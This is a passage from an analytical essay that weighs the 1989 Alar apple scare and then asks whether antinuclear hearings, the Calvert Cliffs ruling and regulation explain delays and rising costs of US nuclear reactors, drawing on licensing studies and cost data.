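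Accounts of the panic have also become exaggerated over time. The American Council on Science and Health's *An Unhappy Anniversary* (1999) describes state troopers chasing a school bus to confiscate a child's apple. Flax's report from the time describes a similar incident in Oregon, but the girl's lunch contained Chilean grapes, which were the subject of a separate scare that began after inspectors found cyanide in two grapes.

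Shoppers, too, may have acted rationally. In a dissertation at Michigan State University, Akgüngör compared what consumers were willing to pay to avoid Alar with the size of the risk they believed they were avoiding. Consumers valued a reduction in that risk much as people value reductions in other health risks. If their beliefs about the size of the risk were wrong, the people who had informed them were largely to blame.

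### What growers lost

In May 1989 the International Apple Institute said that apple sales were down 20 percent and sauce and juice sales were down 30 percent. It estimated that the industry had lost $50 million and could lose another $50 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). By the end of the year the industry's estimate had risen above $250 million. The American Council puts the losses at $250 million for growers and another $125 million for companies that make apple products.

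These figures come from the industry or its defenders. The best independent estimate covers only Washington State. In *Anatomy of a disaster*, O'Rourke (1990) used models that forecast apple prices and estimated that, without the scare, the state's industry would have earned about $130 million more in the 1988–89 season. He concluded that almost all of the loss came out of growers' profits.

*Apple Growers Set Record Gross* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported that Washington growers nevertheless took in a record $493.6 million that year, which raised doubts about a $9.5 million federal bailout. The record is consistent with O'Rourke's figure of $130 million in losses, since growers might have taken in about $620 million if nobody had stopped buying apples. Industry leaders also said that wholesale prices had often been below the cost of production. Growers who had never used Alar lost money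 along with those who had, and some later sued CBS and NRDC without success.

Under pressure from growers, Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for food crops in June 1989, though it still maintained that the product was safe. In November, less than nine months after the broadcast, the EPA announced that it would approve the company's request to cancel all food uses (EPA, *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses*, 1989). The Environmental Working Group's *How 'Bout Them Apples?* (Wiles, Cook and colleagues, 1999) mistakenly describes this voluntary cancellation as a ban by the Bush administration two years after the broadcast.

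### The later tests

In Uniroyal's experiments, researchers put UDMH in the drinking water of mice and rats for two years. The complete results confirmed that UDMH causes tumours in animals. Caroldi's *Daminozide* reviewed them for a 1991 meeting of experts from the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

In the first mouse experiment, 20 of 49 females at the highest dose, 20 parts per million, developed benign lung tumours, compared with 5 of 49 in the control group. Seven had malignant lung tumours, compared with one control. Male mice, which received no more than 10 parts per million, showed no increase.

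A second mouse experiment used doses of 40 and 80 parts per million. Tumours of the blood vessels in the liver appeared in 81 percent of males at the higher dose, against 9 percent of controls. But 98 percent of the males at that dose died before the two-year experiment ended, and many animals had severe liver damage. Caroldi concluded that both doses had probably exceeded the maximum tolerated dose, the same fault that reviewers had found in Toth's work. These experiments produced the early results that prompted the EPA to act.

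The rats provided better evidence. Ten percent of females had liver tumours at both 50 and 100 parts per million, compared with none of the controls. Such tumours are rare in that strain, and the doses caused almost no other harm, so poisoning is unlikely to explain them. Male rats had no increase. Kucewicz incorrectly writes that the rat studies found no carcinogenic effects at any dose.

This evidence leaves the risk to people uncertain. The lowest dose that produced tumours in the first mouse experiment was about 2.7 milligrams per kilogram a day, some 67,000 times the average American's intake in 1988. The 1991 meeting kept its limit for acceptable daily intake of daminozide, provided that the daminozide contained very little UDMH. British reviewers had concluded in 1989 that there was no risk to adults or children, but according to NRDC, the EPA decided in 1992 that the dietary risk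 in 1989 had been unreasonable. The EPA's *R.E.D. Facts Daminozide* (1993) classifies UDMH as a "probable human carcinogen" and puts daminozide in the same group because it produces UDMH. The agency allowed growers to keep using daminozide on ornamental plants in greenhouses.

Later estimates of potency point to a lower risk than either figure from 1989. Gold and colleagues give a dose of 3.96 milligrams for UDMH, an average over the mouse tests that found tumours. A straight line from that dose to the average American intake implies about 5 extra cancers per million over a lifetime. Unlike the EPA's 45, this is not an upper bound, so the two are not directly comparable. Daminozide itself appears to be much weaker than UDMH. California still lists it as a carcinogen, but *Daminozide*, a page from the state's health hazard office (OEHHA), gives its potency as 0.018, about a sixtieth of the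 value the EPA's estimate implies for UDMH.

Gold and colleagues also compare Alar with chemicals that occur naturally in food. By their index, which divides the human dose by the dose that causes tumours in rodents, the caffeic acid in the apples Americans ate was about 20 times as hazardous as the UDMH from Alar. This puts the risk in proportion, but it's a weaker argument for keeping Alar than it looks, because growers could stop spraying Alar but couldn't remove the caffeic acid from apples.

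### An exaggerated number or a late removal?

The case against NRDC rests on its cancer risk estimate of 240 per million. The group took its potency figure from studies that an expert panel had rejected, and the resulting estimate was about ten times what the EPA's data supported. NRDC then hired a firm to publicize the estimate as widely as possible. Of the errors listed earlier, this was a case of overstating a real hazard.

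The case for NRDC is that ending Alar's use on food was the right decision. UDMH causes tumours in two species, and the EPA's own estimate of the risk was far above the agency's limit. Food use ended sixteen years after Toth's first paper, and the EPA had already abandoned two attempts to act. NRDC was also right that regulators should assess the risks to children separately. In 1993 a committee of the National Research Council found that children and adults can differ in their sensitivity to pesticides, usually by less than a factor of ten, and in 1996 Congress passed stricter rules to protect children. The committee's findings support NRDC's general argument, but not its figure for Alar.

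Removing Alar was probably justified under the threshold rule even if the probability of harm was modest, because growers could manage without it. Wiles and colleagues say that apple production continued "without a blip". Most of the cost came from people avoiding all apples, which NRDC had not recommended. By the EPA's revised figures, at least 85 percent of apples had not been sprayed with Alar.

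The campaign's effect is harder to judge because the EPA was already moving against Alar before the broadcast. If the campaign ended children's exposure a year early, it prevented at most about 120 future cancers among the country's 22 million preschoolers, and possibly none, based on the EPA's estimate of 8 cancers per million children from 18 months of exposure. If growers lost $250 million, the cost was at least $2 million for each cancer prevented, although some of that money went to producers of other food. The benefit would be larger if Uniroyal would otherwise have fought the cancellation for years, as it might well have done.

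A more selective boycott would have cost growers much less, but shoppers had no reliable way to organise one. Safeway and other supermarket chains had promised in the mid-1980s to stop stocking treated apples, but in 1988 a laboratory in Oakland tested apples on sale at Safeway and found Alar in 30 percent of them.

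## Did antinuclear hearings and lawsuits delay US reactors?

A company that wanted to run a nuclear reactor in the United States needed two federal licences, and outside opponents could object to both. The industry's supporters came to blame these objections for long delays. Montgomery and Quirk (1978) calculated in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* that the average wait for the first licence rose from 10.5 months for companies that applied in 1966 to 37.7 months for those that applied in 1970.

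### Where outsiders could object

A reactor needed a construction permit and then an operating licence. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued both until 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, describes the steps. The agency's staff examined the safety of the design, usually asking the company several hundred questions, and studied the plant's environmental effects. A committee of outside nuclear experts gave a separate opinion on safety. A three-member licensing board then held a public hearing. Anyone unhappy with the result could go to an appeal board, and eventually to the courts.

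Companies had usually designed only 30 to 35 percent of a reactor by the time they received a construction permit. They finished the design during construction and applied for the operating licence as the plant neared completion. The board held another hearing at that stage if an interested party asked for one.

Intervenors first filed a list of objections, and the board threw out many of them before the hearing. At the McGuire plant in North Carolina, for example, a local group filed 223 objections and the board admitted about a dozen, according to Linda Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979). Intervenors could argue that a plant would break a safety rule, but not normally that the rule was too weak. Boards called such objections "generic" and left them to separate proceedings in which the agency wrote rules for all reactors.

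Taking a full part in a permit case cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, mostly for lawyers and expert witnesses. The same local group entered another case without a lawyer, agreed to a shortened hearing, and then discovered that the rules barred the journal articles it had collected on radiation. Of the 92 permit cases in Cohen's sample that ended before 1977, 18 percent had no intervenor and 33 percent had a well-funded one.

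### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland argued that the AEC was not doing this properly, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court agreed. Benson (2022) explains in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* that the AEC now had to write its own environmental impact statement for each plant, instead of relying on reports from the company and reviews by other agencies. Besides radiation, it had to consider every other kind of environmental damage, such as the effect of warm cooling water on a river. According to Ehrlich, the ruling also required the agency to compare each proposed plant with alternatives that used other fuels at other sites.

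The AEC now had to conduct environmental reviews for plants that companies were already building or running, as well as for new applications. It chose not to appeal. James Schlesinger, who became its chairman the following month, told the industry that the agency existed to serve the public and would not fight the industry's battles. The two reactors at Calvert Cliffs eventually received their operating licences.

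Benson quotes a history of the industry that says licensing "came to a standstill for 18 months". That is too strong, since Cohen's sample alone includes nine construction permits and six operating licences that the AEC issued in 1972. But reviews did become much longer. Benson divides the construction permits into three groups:

| Application | Average review |
|---|---|
| Permit issued before the ruling | 14 months |
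| Filed before the ruling, permit issued after it | 40 months |
| Filed after the ruling | 33 months |

The jump from 14 to 40 months overstates the effect of the ruling, partly because the second group could include only the slow applications from 1969. If the AEC handled a 1969 application quickly, it issued the permit before July 1971, which put the case in the first group. The 33-month average for later applications does not have this problem, and it is still more than double 14 months.

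Reviews were already getting longer before the court ruled, which is why Benson says the ruling can't explain the whole pattern. Montgomery and Quirk point to the AEC's workload as another cause. Companies committed themselves to about 50 new reactors in 1966 and 1967, more than the AEC's staff could easily handle, and by the end of 1967, 26 plants were waiting for permits.

### Which objections went with delay

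Cohen made the most detailed attempt to measure how intervenors affected individual cases. She studied 116 reactors whose owners applied for permits between 1966 and 1974, leaving out extra units at the same site with identical histories. She read the published decisions, sorted the objections into six types and recorded the outcome of each.

To estimate delay, she treated the wait for a permit as a sum:

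months = 15.1 + effect of the year of application + effects of the types of objection raised

The expected wait for a 1966 application with no intervenors is 15.1 months. Applying in 1970 adds 13.7 months, and an objection about accidents adds 11.2, so a 1970 application with such an objection would take about 40 months. Each year has its own term, so the effects of objections come from comparing reactors whose owners applied in the same year. She left the 1974 applications out of this calculation because many were still unfinished.

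| Type of objection | Rejected or set aside | Added months (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the environmental review | 23 of 27 | 6.4 (3.4) |
| Environmental damage, such as from cooling water | 14 of 22 | −2.2 (2.9) |
| Safety in normal operation | 20 of 24 | 0.5 (3.3) |
| Accidents, including emergency cooling | 18 of 18 | 11.2 (3.5) |
| Quality control, evacuation and security | 14 of 14 | 7.1 (3.2) |
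| Procedure, such as bias on the board | 21 of 41 | −3.7 (2.9) |

With a margin of two standard errors on either side to allow for chance, the estimated delay was roughly 4 to 18 months for objections about accidents and 1 to 14 months for the mixed group of objections about quality control, evacuation and security. For objections about the form of the environmental review, the range just includes zero. The other three types had no clear effect. A case with all six types would take about 19 months longer than one with none.

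Intervenors lost about 85 percent of their substantive arguments, meaning those not about procedure. Benson counts 89 of 103 as rejected or set aside. The rows of the table in Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), give 89 of 105, and the difference comes from a small error in her printed totals. A few of the 89 may have been partial successes, because nine objections went to "a different forum", which Cohen says usually meant that the two sides had settled the matter before the hearing.

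Only four substantive objections led to a major concession. In two, intervenors forced companies to build cooling towers, and the third was Calvert Cliffs. In the fourth, over the Nine Mile Point plant in New York, the AEC agreed to consider whether saving energy could make a new reactor unnecessary. The board still approved the plant, reasoning that the company could close older plants if demand fell short. Demand did fall short, and the company soon delayed the reactor by a year as a result.

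### Why losing objections took so long to reject

The 32 objections about accidents, quality control, evacuation and security all failed, yet cases that included them ran longest. Cohen rejected the obvious explanation that intervenors were stalling, because procedural objections, the natural way to stall, did not lengthen cases. They appeared in 94 percent of the cases with well-funded intervenors.

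Her own explanation was that the regulator was unsure how safe reactors were. Boards could exclude generic objections from the start, but they often let intervenors argue them at length before ruling that the objections belonged elsewhere. The staff also prepared more carefully when they expected a contest. In the Catawba case, which took 35 months, the board rejected the intervenors' argument about emergency cooling, but both the board and the staff had their own worries about the cooling system.

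Several other case histories support her. The permit for the Beaver Valley 2 reactor in Pennsylvania took 18 months, although intervenors contested it, mainly over low doses of radiation. Grand Gulf in Mississippi, whose owner applied in the same year, waited 22 months for a permit that nobody contested. The permit for the Forked River reactor in New Jersey was also uncontested but took 37 months, largely because the AEC needed 26 months to assemble a licensing board.

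Still, her figures can't show what would have happened without intervenors. A reactor close to a town or an earthquake fault is more likely to attract objections about accidents, and it would probably have worried the staff anyway. A long case also gives intervenors more time to think of objections. Both problems would make 11.2 months an overestimate of the delay the objections caused.

Comparing reactors from the same year has the opposite weakness, because it misses any delay that intervenors imposed on all reactors. No private group contested the Hartsville plant in Tennessee, but its permit took 32 months. The Comptroller General found about seven months of unnecessary delay. Much of it was the NRC's own slowness, including 33 days to publish a short notice. But the NRC had also stopped issuing permits for three months in 1976, after opponents of other reactors won a court case about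 nuclear waste. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1978.

Montgomery and Quirk, who had helped compile the licensing decisions that Cohen used, gave more weight to such effects. In contested cases, the average wait rose from 13.8 months for 1966 applications to 40.8 months for 1970 applications. Uncontested cases also took almost 20 months longer, rising from 8.7 to 28.3 months, although there were only seven of them in 1966 and three in 1970. Montgomery and Quirk blamed shortages of staff and equipment for most of the rise in costs before 1970. After that, they thought the largest cause was new rules that intervenors had brought about, including the environmental reviews.

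This is compatible with Cohen's finding that intervenors rarely won individual cases, because a single victory like Calvert Cliffs could change the requirements for every reactor in the country.

### States, operating licences and safety

Benson had better data than researchers had in the 1970s, including records of how reactors performed once they were running. He measured state governments' involvement by counting the documents they filed in each case. States filed an average of 28 documents in operating-licence cases and about two in construction-permit cases.

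Among reactors whose owners applied in the same year, a one-standard-deviation increase in state filings, which is fairly large, was associated with an operating-licence review about 9 percent longer. That is about four months on a 46-month review, the average length for reviews under way at the time of the Calvert Cliffs ruling. The link falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance across all 122 reactors. It is stronger among later reactors, reaching 31 percent for the 43 whose owners applied in or after 1975.

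Benson says his methods do not establish causes. He counted the documents but did not analyse their content, so he can't tell whether a state was opposing a reactor or supporting it. A review that runs long for other reasons also gives a state more time to file documents. Companies' amendments to their own safety reports were a stronger predictor of review length. A one-standard-deviation increase in amendments was associated with a 29 percent longer review. Some amendments followed demands from the regulator's staff, while others reflected changes the company wanted.

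He then asked whether reactors with longer operating-licence reviews were safer. From 1984 every plant had to report the same kinds of safety incident, such as unplanned shutdowns and failures of safety equipment. Using reports up to 2020, he found that a 1 percent longer review was associated with 0.4 percent fewer incidents a month, after adjusting for the reactors' age and technology and for economic and political conditions.

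If longer reviews caused the improvement, the delay brought the public some benefit. But companies careful enough to satisfy a demanding review may have run their plants better anyway. The incidents were also mostly minor, so their decline is only indirect evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

Other evidence suggests that intervenors sometimes helped. An AEC appeal board wrote in 1974 that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that boards later examined. Ehrlich gives two examples that applied to all reactors: the reliability of emergency cooling and a problem with the density of fuel rods.

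### Delays that had nothing to do with hearings

Ehrlich compared reactors' actual progress with their planned schedules. He looked first at 24 projects that received construction permits in the mid-1970s. On average, they ran 10 months past the NRC's 21-month target. He attributed about six months of the delay to disputes over safety and environmental standards and about six to public participation. These add up to more than 10 months because they often overlapped.

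The six-month figure for public participation is shaky. His table lists public participation as a source of delay in only six of the 24 projects, compared with eight for changes to the basic design and seven for geology and earthquakes. But he also says that intervenors and companies settled many disputes informally, which may account for some of the difference.

Most of the lost time came later. He examined 84 reactors under construction in August 1977 and found that their owners had already put back the expected completion dates by an average of 26 months:

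| Cause of delay during construction | Months per reactor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 7.1 | 27% |
| Trouble raising money | 5.0 | 19% |
| Government, courts and referendums | 5.0 | 19% |
| Problems managing the project | 4.7 | 18% |
| Unexplained | 2.3 | 9% |
| Strikes and low productivity | 1.0 | 4% |
| Late or faulty materials | 1.0 | 4% |

The NRC accounted for only about two of the five months in the government row. Much of the rest came from court decisions and referendums. In 1976, for example, Missouri voters stopped companies from charging customers for plants still under construction, and the owner of the two Callaway reactors postponed them. Ehrlich judged that about two-thirds of the delay in licensing and construction would have occurred whatever Congress did to the licensing process.

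One cause of delay could hide another. Duke Power postponed Catawba because it lacked money, but the review of the emergency cooling system would have delayed the plant anyway. Regulation may also have contributed to the lack of money by making investors nervous. Ehrlich thought this effect was small. He cited a study by New York's utility regulator, which found that investors paid no less for the securities of companies that used nuclear power than for those of companies that used coal.

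### What a year's delay cost

A company building a reactor borrows money years before it has any electricity to sell. If work stops, it goes on paying interest on everything it has spent so far. Ehrlich's example is a 1,100-megawatt reactor costing $1.2 million per megawatt, or $1.32 billion in all. If the reactor is 40 percent built and the interest rate is 9 percent, a one-year delay costs:

$1.32 billion × 0.40 × 0.09 = $47.5 million

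That is 3.6 percent of the price of the plant. The same delay would add about $6 million in interest if 5 percent of the money had been spent, and $107 million if 90 percent had been spent. An objection that delayed an operating licence, when the reactor was nearly finished, could therefore cost the company far more than one that delayed a construction permit.

Some of this interest only compensates lenders for inflation. Ehrlich assumed that prices would rise 7 percent a year, which leaves a real interest rate of about 2 percent and a real cost of roughly $11 million in the example. The company also has to replace the electricity that the reactor would have produced. He estimated that this would cost $2.5 million a month, assuming that old oil-burning plants supplied it. If demand had fallen and nobody needed the electricity yet, the delay would have cost much less.

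Cohen's thesis gives higher figures. She estimated that each extra month of licensing raised the real cost of a plant by a little under 1 percent. In her introduction she gives premiums of up to 10 percent, but her detailed results range from 5.6 percent for objections to the environmental review to 15.8 percent for objections about accidents. The 15.8 percent figure assumes a delay of 18.3 months, because the thesis used a different model from the later article.

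Ehrlich's method gives a much smaller cost for the same delay. Before a permit was issued, interest and replacement electricity cost about $2.8 million a month, so 18.3 months would cost $51 million, or just under 4 percent of the price. Cohen also counted costs such as broken contracts with suppliers and workers, but these seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. Her estimate may have included the cost of expensive design changes at the plants with the longest reviews. It was also imprecise, and about two-thirds of the reactors she studied were unfinished, so she had to rely on their owners' forecasts of the final cost. She notes that a 1978 study for the RAND Corporation found that permit time probably did not significantly affect cost.

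### How much hearings can explain

The time needed to plan, license and build a reactor rose from six or seven years in the late 1960s to 10 or 11 in the late 1970s. Objections raised in a reactor's own case can account for several months of that increase at a typical plant, and for a year or more at some. A few plants were delayed much longer. The permit for the Bailly reactor in Indiana took 45 months. Opponents, who feared for the groundwater of a neighbouring lakeshore park, took their case as far as the Supreme Court, and work on the site stopped several times.

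Hearings can't explain the largest construction delays, which followed from weak demand and a shortage of money. Comparing contested reactors with uncontested ones can't measure the full effect of hearings, because the environmental reviews and the new emergency cooling rules applied to both. The comparison also leaves out companies that decided against a reactor because they feared a long fight. These indirect effects could be larger than the direct ones, and they matter more for the rise in reactor costs, which also had several other causes.

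The boards' decisions are also poor evidence of whether the intervenors' warnings were false alarms. When a board called an objection about accidents generic, it decided that the question should be settled elsewhere and left open whether the reactor was safe. Companies could lose a year to an argument that nobody had yet shown to be right or wrong.

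## Why US reactors became expensive

Hearings lengthened the licensing of many reactors but explain little of the rise in price. An American reactor started in 1974 or 1975 took nearly four times as much labour, material and equipment per unit of capacity as one started eight years earlier. Critics could also have contributed to this increase by persuading Congress, the courts or the regulator to impose stricter rules.

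The usual measure is overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if a company could build it at once and pay no interest during construction. The US Department of Energy's statistical agency calculated it for 75 reactors in the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986). The costs below are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity:

| Construction began | Reactors | Owners' first estimate | Final overnight cost | Months expected | Months taken |
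|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 74 | 112 |

The fall in the last row is probably misleading. The agency left out reactors due to open after 1986, so the slowest of the projects that started late are missing.

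With interest included, the cost rose from about $700 to $3,100 per kilowatt between the first group and the 1974–75 group. Overnight cost accounted for about three-quarters of that increase. The rest came from interest, longer construction times, and wages and material prices that rose faster than general inflation while the plants were being built.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* compares cost trends for reactors finished before and after the accident, among those started between 1967 and 1978. Overnight cost rose by 190 percent over the period for the 48 finished before it, and by 50 to 200 percent, from a higher starting point, for the 51 finished afterwards.

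### Inflation, interest and the price of coal plants

Neither general inflation nor interest can explain these figures, because they are overnight costs in constant dollars, which exclude both. Both did raise customers' bills. Interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of plants started in the mid-1960s and about 65 percent for those started in the mid-1970s. After inflation, though, interest rates were negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. They became a heavy burden in real terms only after 1981, for companies that still had unfinished reactors.

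Coal plants offer a rough check on how much of the rise was specific to nuclear power. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, compared the two in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 study. Between plants completed in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, the real cost of reactors rose more than fivefold and that of coal plants about threefold. Coal plants therefore had much of the same increase, although they also had to add pollution controls, which environmental groups had wanted.

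Charles Komanoff, an energy consultant who criticised the industry's forecasts, reports in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* (Komanoff, 1985) that a reactor cost 1.05 times as much to build as a coal plant in 1971 and 1.5 times as much in 1978. Because nuclear fuel is cheap, a reactor could cost 20 to 40 percent more to build than a coal plant and still produce electricity at the same price. On his figures, the average new reactor exceeded that margin before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

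### New rules for half-built plants

Komanoff blamed the combination of safety requirements that grew stricter while plants were under construction and managers who failed to cope with them. His best-known evidence is a count of regulatory guides, in which the regulator described acceptable ways to design and build a reactor. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, the number of guides rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

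A rule introduced during construction costs more than the same rule introduced at the start, because the company has to pay for the original work, for tearing it out and for doing it again. American companies were especially exposed to these costs because they began building with much of the design unfinished.

The count shows that the rules multiplied, but it is a poor measure of what they cost, since a guide that changed some paperwork counts as much as one that changed the cooling system. The Energy Information Administration tried a measure of the number of regulations in its own analysis and found that it predicted costs no better than the passage of time did. The number of regulations, the industry's experience and its size all grew together, so the analysis could not separate their effects.

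The agency could estimate the effect of two broader variables. Other things being equal, overnight cost rose about 9 percent for each year later that construction started, and 1.2 percent for every 1 percent increase in construction time. The agency warned against reading the second figure as the cost of delay alone. On a long project, idle workers still have to be paid, experienced ones leave and the rest tire, and a new rule is more likely to take effect before the work is finished.

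Slower growth in electricity demand indirectly raised the cost of reactors. Demand grew 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972 but only 2.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1982. Companies cancelled more than 100 reactors between 1972 and 1983 and slowed work on others. The delays gave the regulator more time to change the requirements, so some owners paid to meet new rules that they would have avoided if they had needed the electricity sooner.

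### Supervisors, engineers and missing tools

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a government database that divided the cost of a standard Westinghouse reactor into 61 accounts, such as the turbine or on-site supervision. They calculated each account's share of the plant's total cost increase between 1976 and 1987.

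Indirect costs accounted for 72 percent of the rise. These are the costs of supporting construction rather than of the physical plant, such as engineering, scheduling, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. Pielke cites this figure as evidence that rule changes during construction drove costs up. The database's compilers blamed new rules and designers' reactions to them, but also poor planning and low morale. They did not say how much each cause contributed, so the 72 percent does not measure the effect of regulation alone.

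Workers also got less done. Between 1976 and 1987, the steel they installed per hour fell by 40 percent and the concrete by 50 percent, with a sharp drop just after Three Mile Island. Productivity fell five to six times as fast as in American construction generally. Interviews with workers suggested that they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours. In a survey at six plants, a lack of materials and tools accounted for 27 percent of the unproductive time, which is hard to blame on a safety regulator.

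The group also tried to measure how safety rules affected the cost of one structure, the containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The group attributed about 30 percent of the increase to inspectors and safety checks that interrupted work, about 30 percent to redesign, and the rest to other declines in on-site performance.

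That first 30 percent is the closest thing to a measurement of the cost of safety regulation, but it can't be applied to the whole reactor. The direct cost of the containment was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987. About 80 percent of the increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a new design with a steel shell five times as thick. The researchers also used their own judgement to assign a cause to each change, and they attributed the fall in productivity to all three causes.

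### Custom plants and absent owners

Many engineers blame the American habit of building every plant differently. Four companies supplied reactors, and about 20 engineering firms adapted them to the wishes of different owners. In France, one company supplied the reactors and the state utility did the engineering itself. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel compared the two countries and found that costs fell by about 10 percent with each doubling of experience, provided the same firm was building the same design.

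Eash-Gates and colleagues found no such saving within American reactor models. Costs rose in all four of the most-built models, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. The two findings are compatible, because American plants with the same reactor often had different builders and different equipment around it.

Management affected costs whatever the reactor design. The Energy Information Administration found that companies that ran their own construction projects paid about 35 percent less than those that hired an outside manager, and that only the first group's costs fell with experience. Building bigger reactors also raised costs. A 25 percent larger plant should have cost 12 percent less per kilowatt, but it took 18 percent longer to build, and the extra time added more to the cost than the larger size saved.

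The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had an overnight cost of about $10,800 per kilowatt in 2023 dollars. Pielke cites a Department of Energy report that blames failed component tests, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and an inexperienced workforce. Regulation was strict there too, but Vogtle's builders repeated several mistakes of the 1970s without facing a protest movement like the one of that decade.

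### What Three Mile Island added

After the accident, the regulator paused licensing and then issued hundreds of new requirements, covering everything from backup cooling to fire protection. Many applied to reactors already under construction. *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, reports that reactors under construction at the time of the accident and finished later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

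The accident did not cause all of that difference, because most reactors in the later group had also started later, when costs were already higher. If the gap in starting dates was five years, cost growth of 9 percent a year would have raised costs by a factor of 1.5 even without an accident, leaving a factor of about 1.8 for everything else. Hultman and Koomey (2013) add that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

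Costs also varied widely among reactors under the same regulator. St. Lucie 2 in Florida opened in 1983 after about six years of construction, at an overnight cost of $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. The most expensive reactors completed after the accident cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt.

The Breakthrough Institute argues that the new rules were out of proportion to the danger. About two million people near Three Mile Island received an average radiation dose one-sixth that of a chest X-ray, and long-term studies found no detectable health effects. This is good evidence that the accident did little harm to the public, but weaker evidence against the rules, which were meant to prevent a meltdown in which the containment might fail.

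### Seven countries and a dispute

If costs had risen equally everywhere, American critics and regulators could hardly be the main cause. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, which was 58 percent of all the reactors ever built. It found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell by 50 percent in South Korea. It concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

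Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected both the data and the conclusion. They objected that:

- Overnight cost leaves out interest, a large expense for any plant that takes years to build.
- The French figures came from an audit that omitted €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs.
- Early falls in cost came from small demonstration reactors that had little in common with later ones.
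- South Korea was the only country where costs fell in the modern era, and its figures came from the national nuclear utility without an independent audit.

In *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues noted that the earlier paper variously gave the number of South Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28. Some of the reactors were unfinished, so their costs were probably estimates. In their own sample of 180 reactors, the median project ran 65 percent over budget.

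Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that a budget overrun measures how bad the forecast was, whereas their paper was about how actual costs changed over time. They also said that including interest would hide any trend in construction costs behind differences in countries' financial conditions. Both points hold if the question is why plants took more labour and material. But, as the critics say, an investor deciding whether to build a plant needs to know the full cost.

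The objection about South Korea is harder to answer. Without South Korea, costs in the remaining countries mostly rose from the 1970s, though more slowly than in the United States. China appears to be another exception. Pielke cites a 2025 study of China's 58 operating reactors, in which overnight cost fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt for a plant started in 1987 to about $1,300 for the latest design. The study attributes the fall to Chinese components replacing imported ones. However, independent checks on Chinese costs are scarce, and labour is much cheaper there.

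The comparison suggests that some feature of large modern reactors raised costs in most Western countries, and that conditions specific to the United States raised them further. Outside opposition could explain the extra increase, but South Korea and France also differed from the United States in having a single state-backed utility and repeating the same designs.

Benson tested a related idea in a second paper, *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Benson, 2022). A reactor's risks fall on its neighbours while its benefits spread across the country, so he expected slower construction where local governments have more power to object. Among reactors with similar designs, a one-standard-deviation increase in political decentralisation was associated with about 9.5 percent more construction time, or eight months for a typical large reactor. The link disappeared when he compared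 only reactors of the same model, perhaps because few countries share a model. He measured time rather than cost, and the effect, even if real, is far too small to explain a quadrupling.

### Rules that critics did not write

Critics can't simply be blamed even for the costs that clearly came from regulation. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through a room that held the cables for several safety systems meant to back each other up. Running those cables through the same room was a real fault, and the fire would have exposed it even if no campaigner had ever mentioned it. The regulator responded with new fire protection standards, which the industry has called excessive ever since.

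Both causes could affect a single plant. A commenter on Pielke's article who identifies himself as the regulator's former project manager for Shoreham, on Long Island, recalls that the owner had to install new emergency generators because the original manufacturer had ignored quality rules. The county and the governor also refused to take part in evacuation planning. Shoreham never ran above 5 percent of full power.

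Critics' clearest contribution to higher costs was the Calvert Cliffs ruling. The Breakthrough Institute, which mistakenly attributes the ruling to the Supreme Court, says that reactors completed under the resulting rules cost about 25 percent more than earlier ones and took more than two years longer. These figures probably overstate the ruling's effect, because the before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of every other change in the early 1970s.

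### How much to charge to the critics

The Energy Information Administration's two estimates allow a rough division of the rise between 1966–67 and 1974–75. Starting eight years later, at 9 percent a year, doubles the cost. Construction time rose from 91 to 132 months, which multiplies it again:

1.09⁸ × (132 ÷ 91)^1.2 ≈ 2.0 × 1.6 ≈ 3.1

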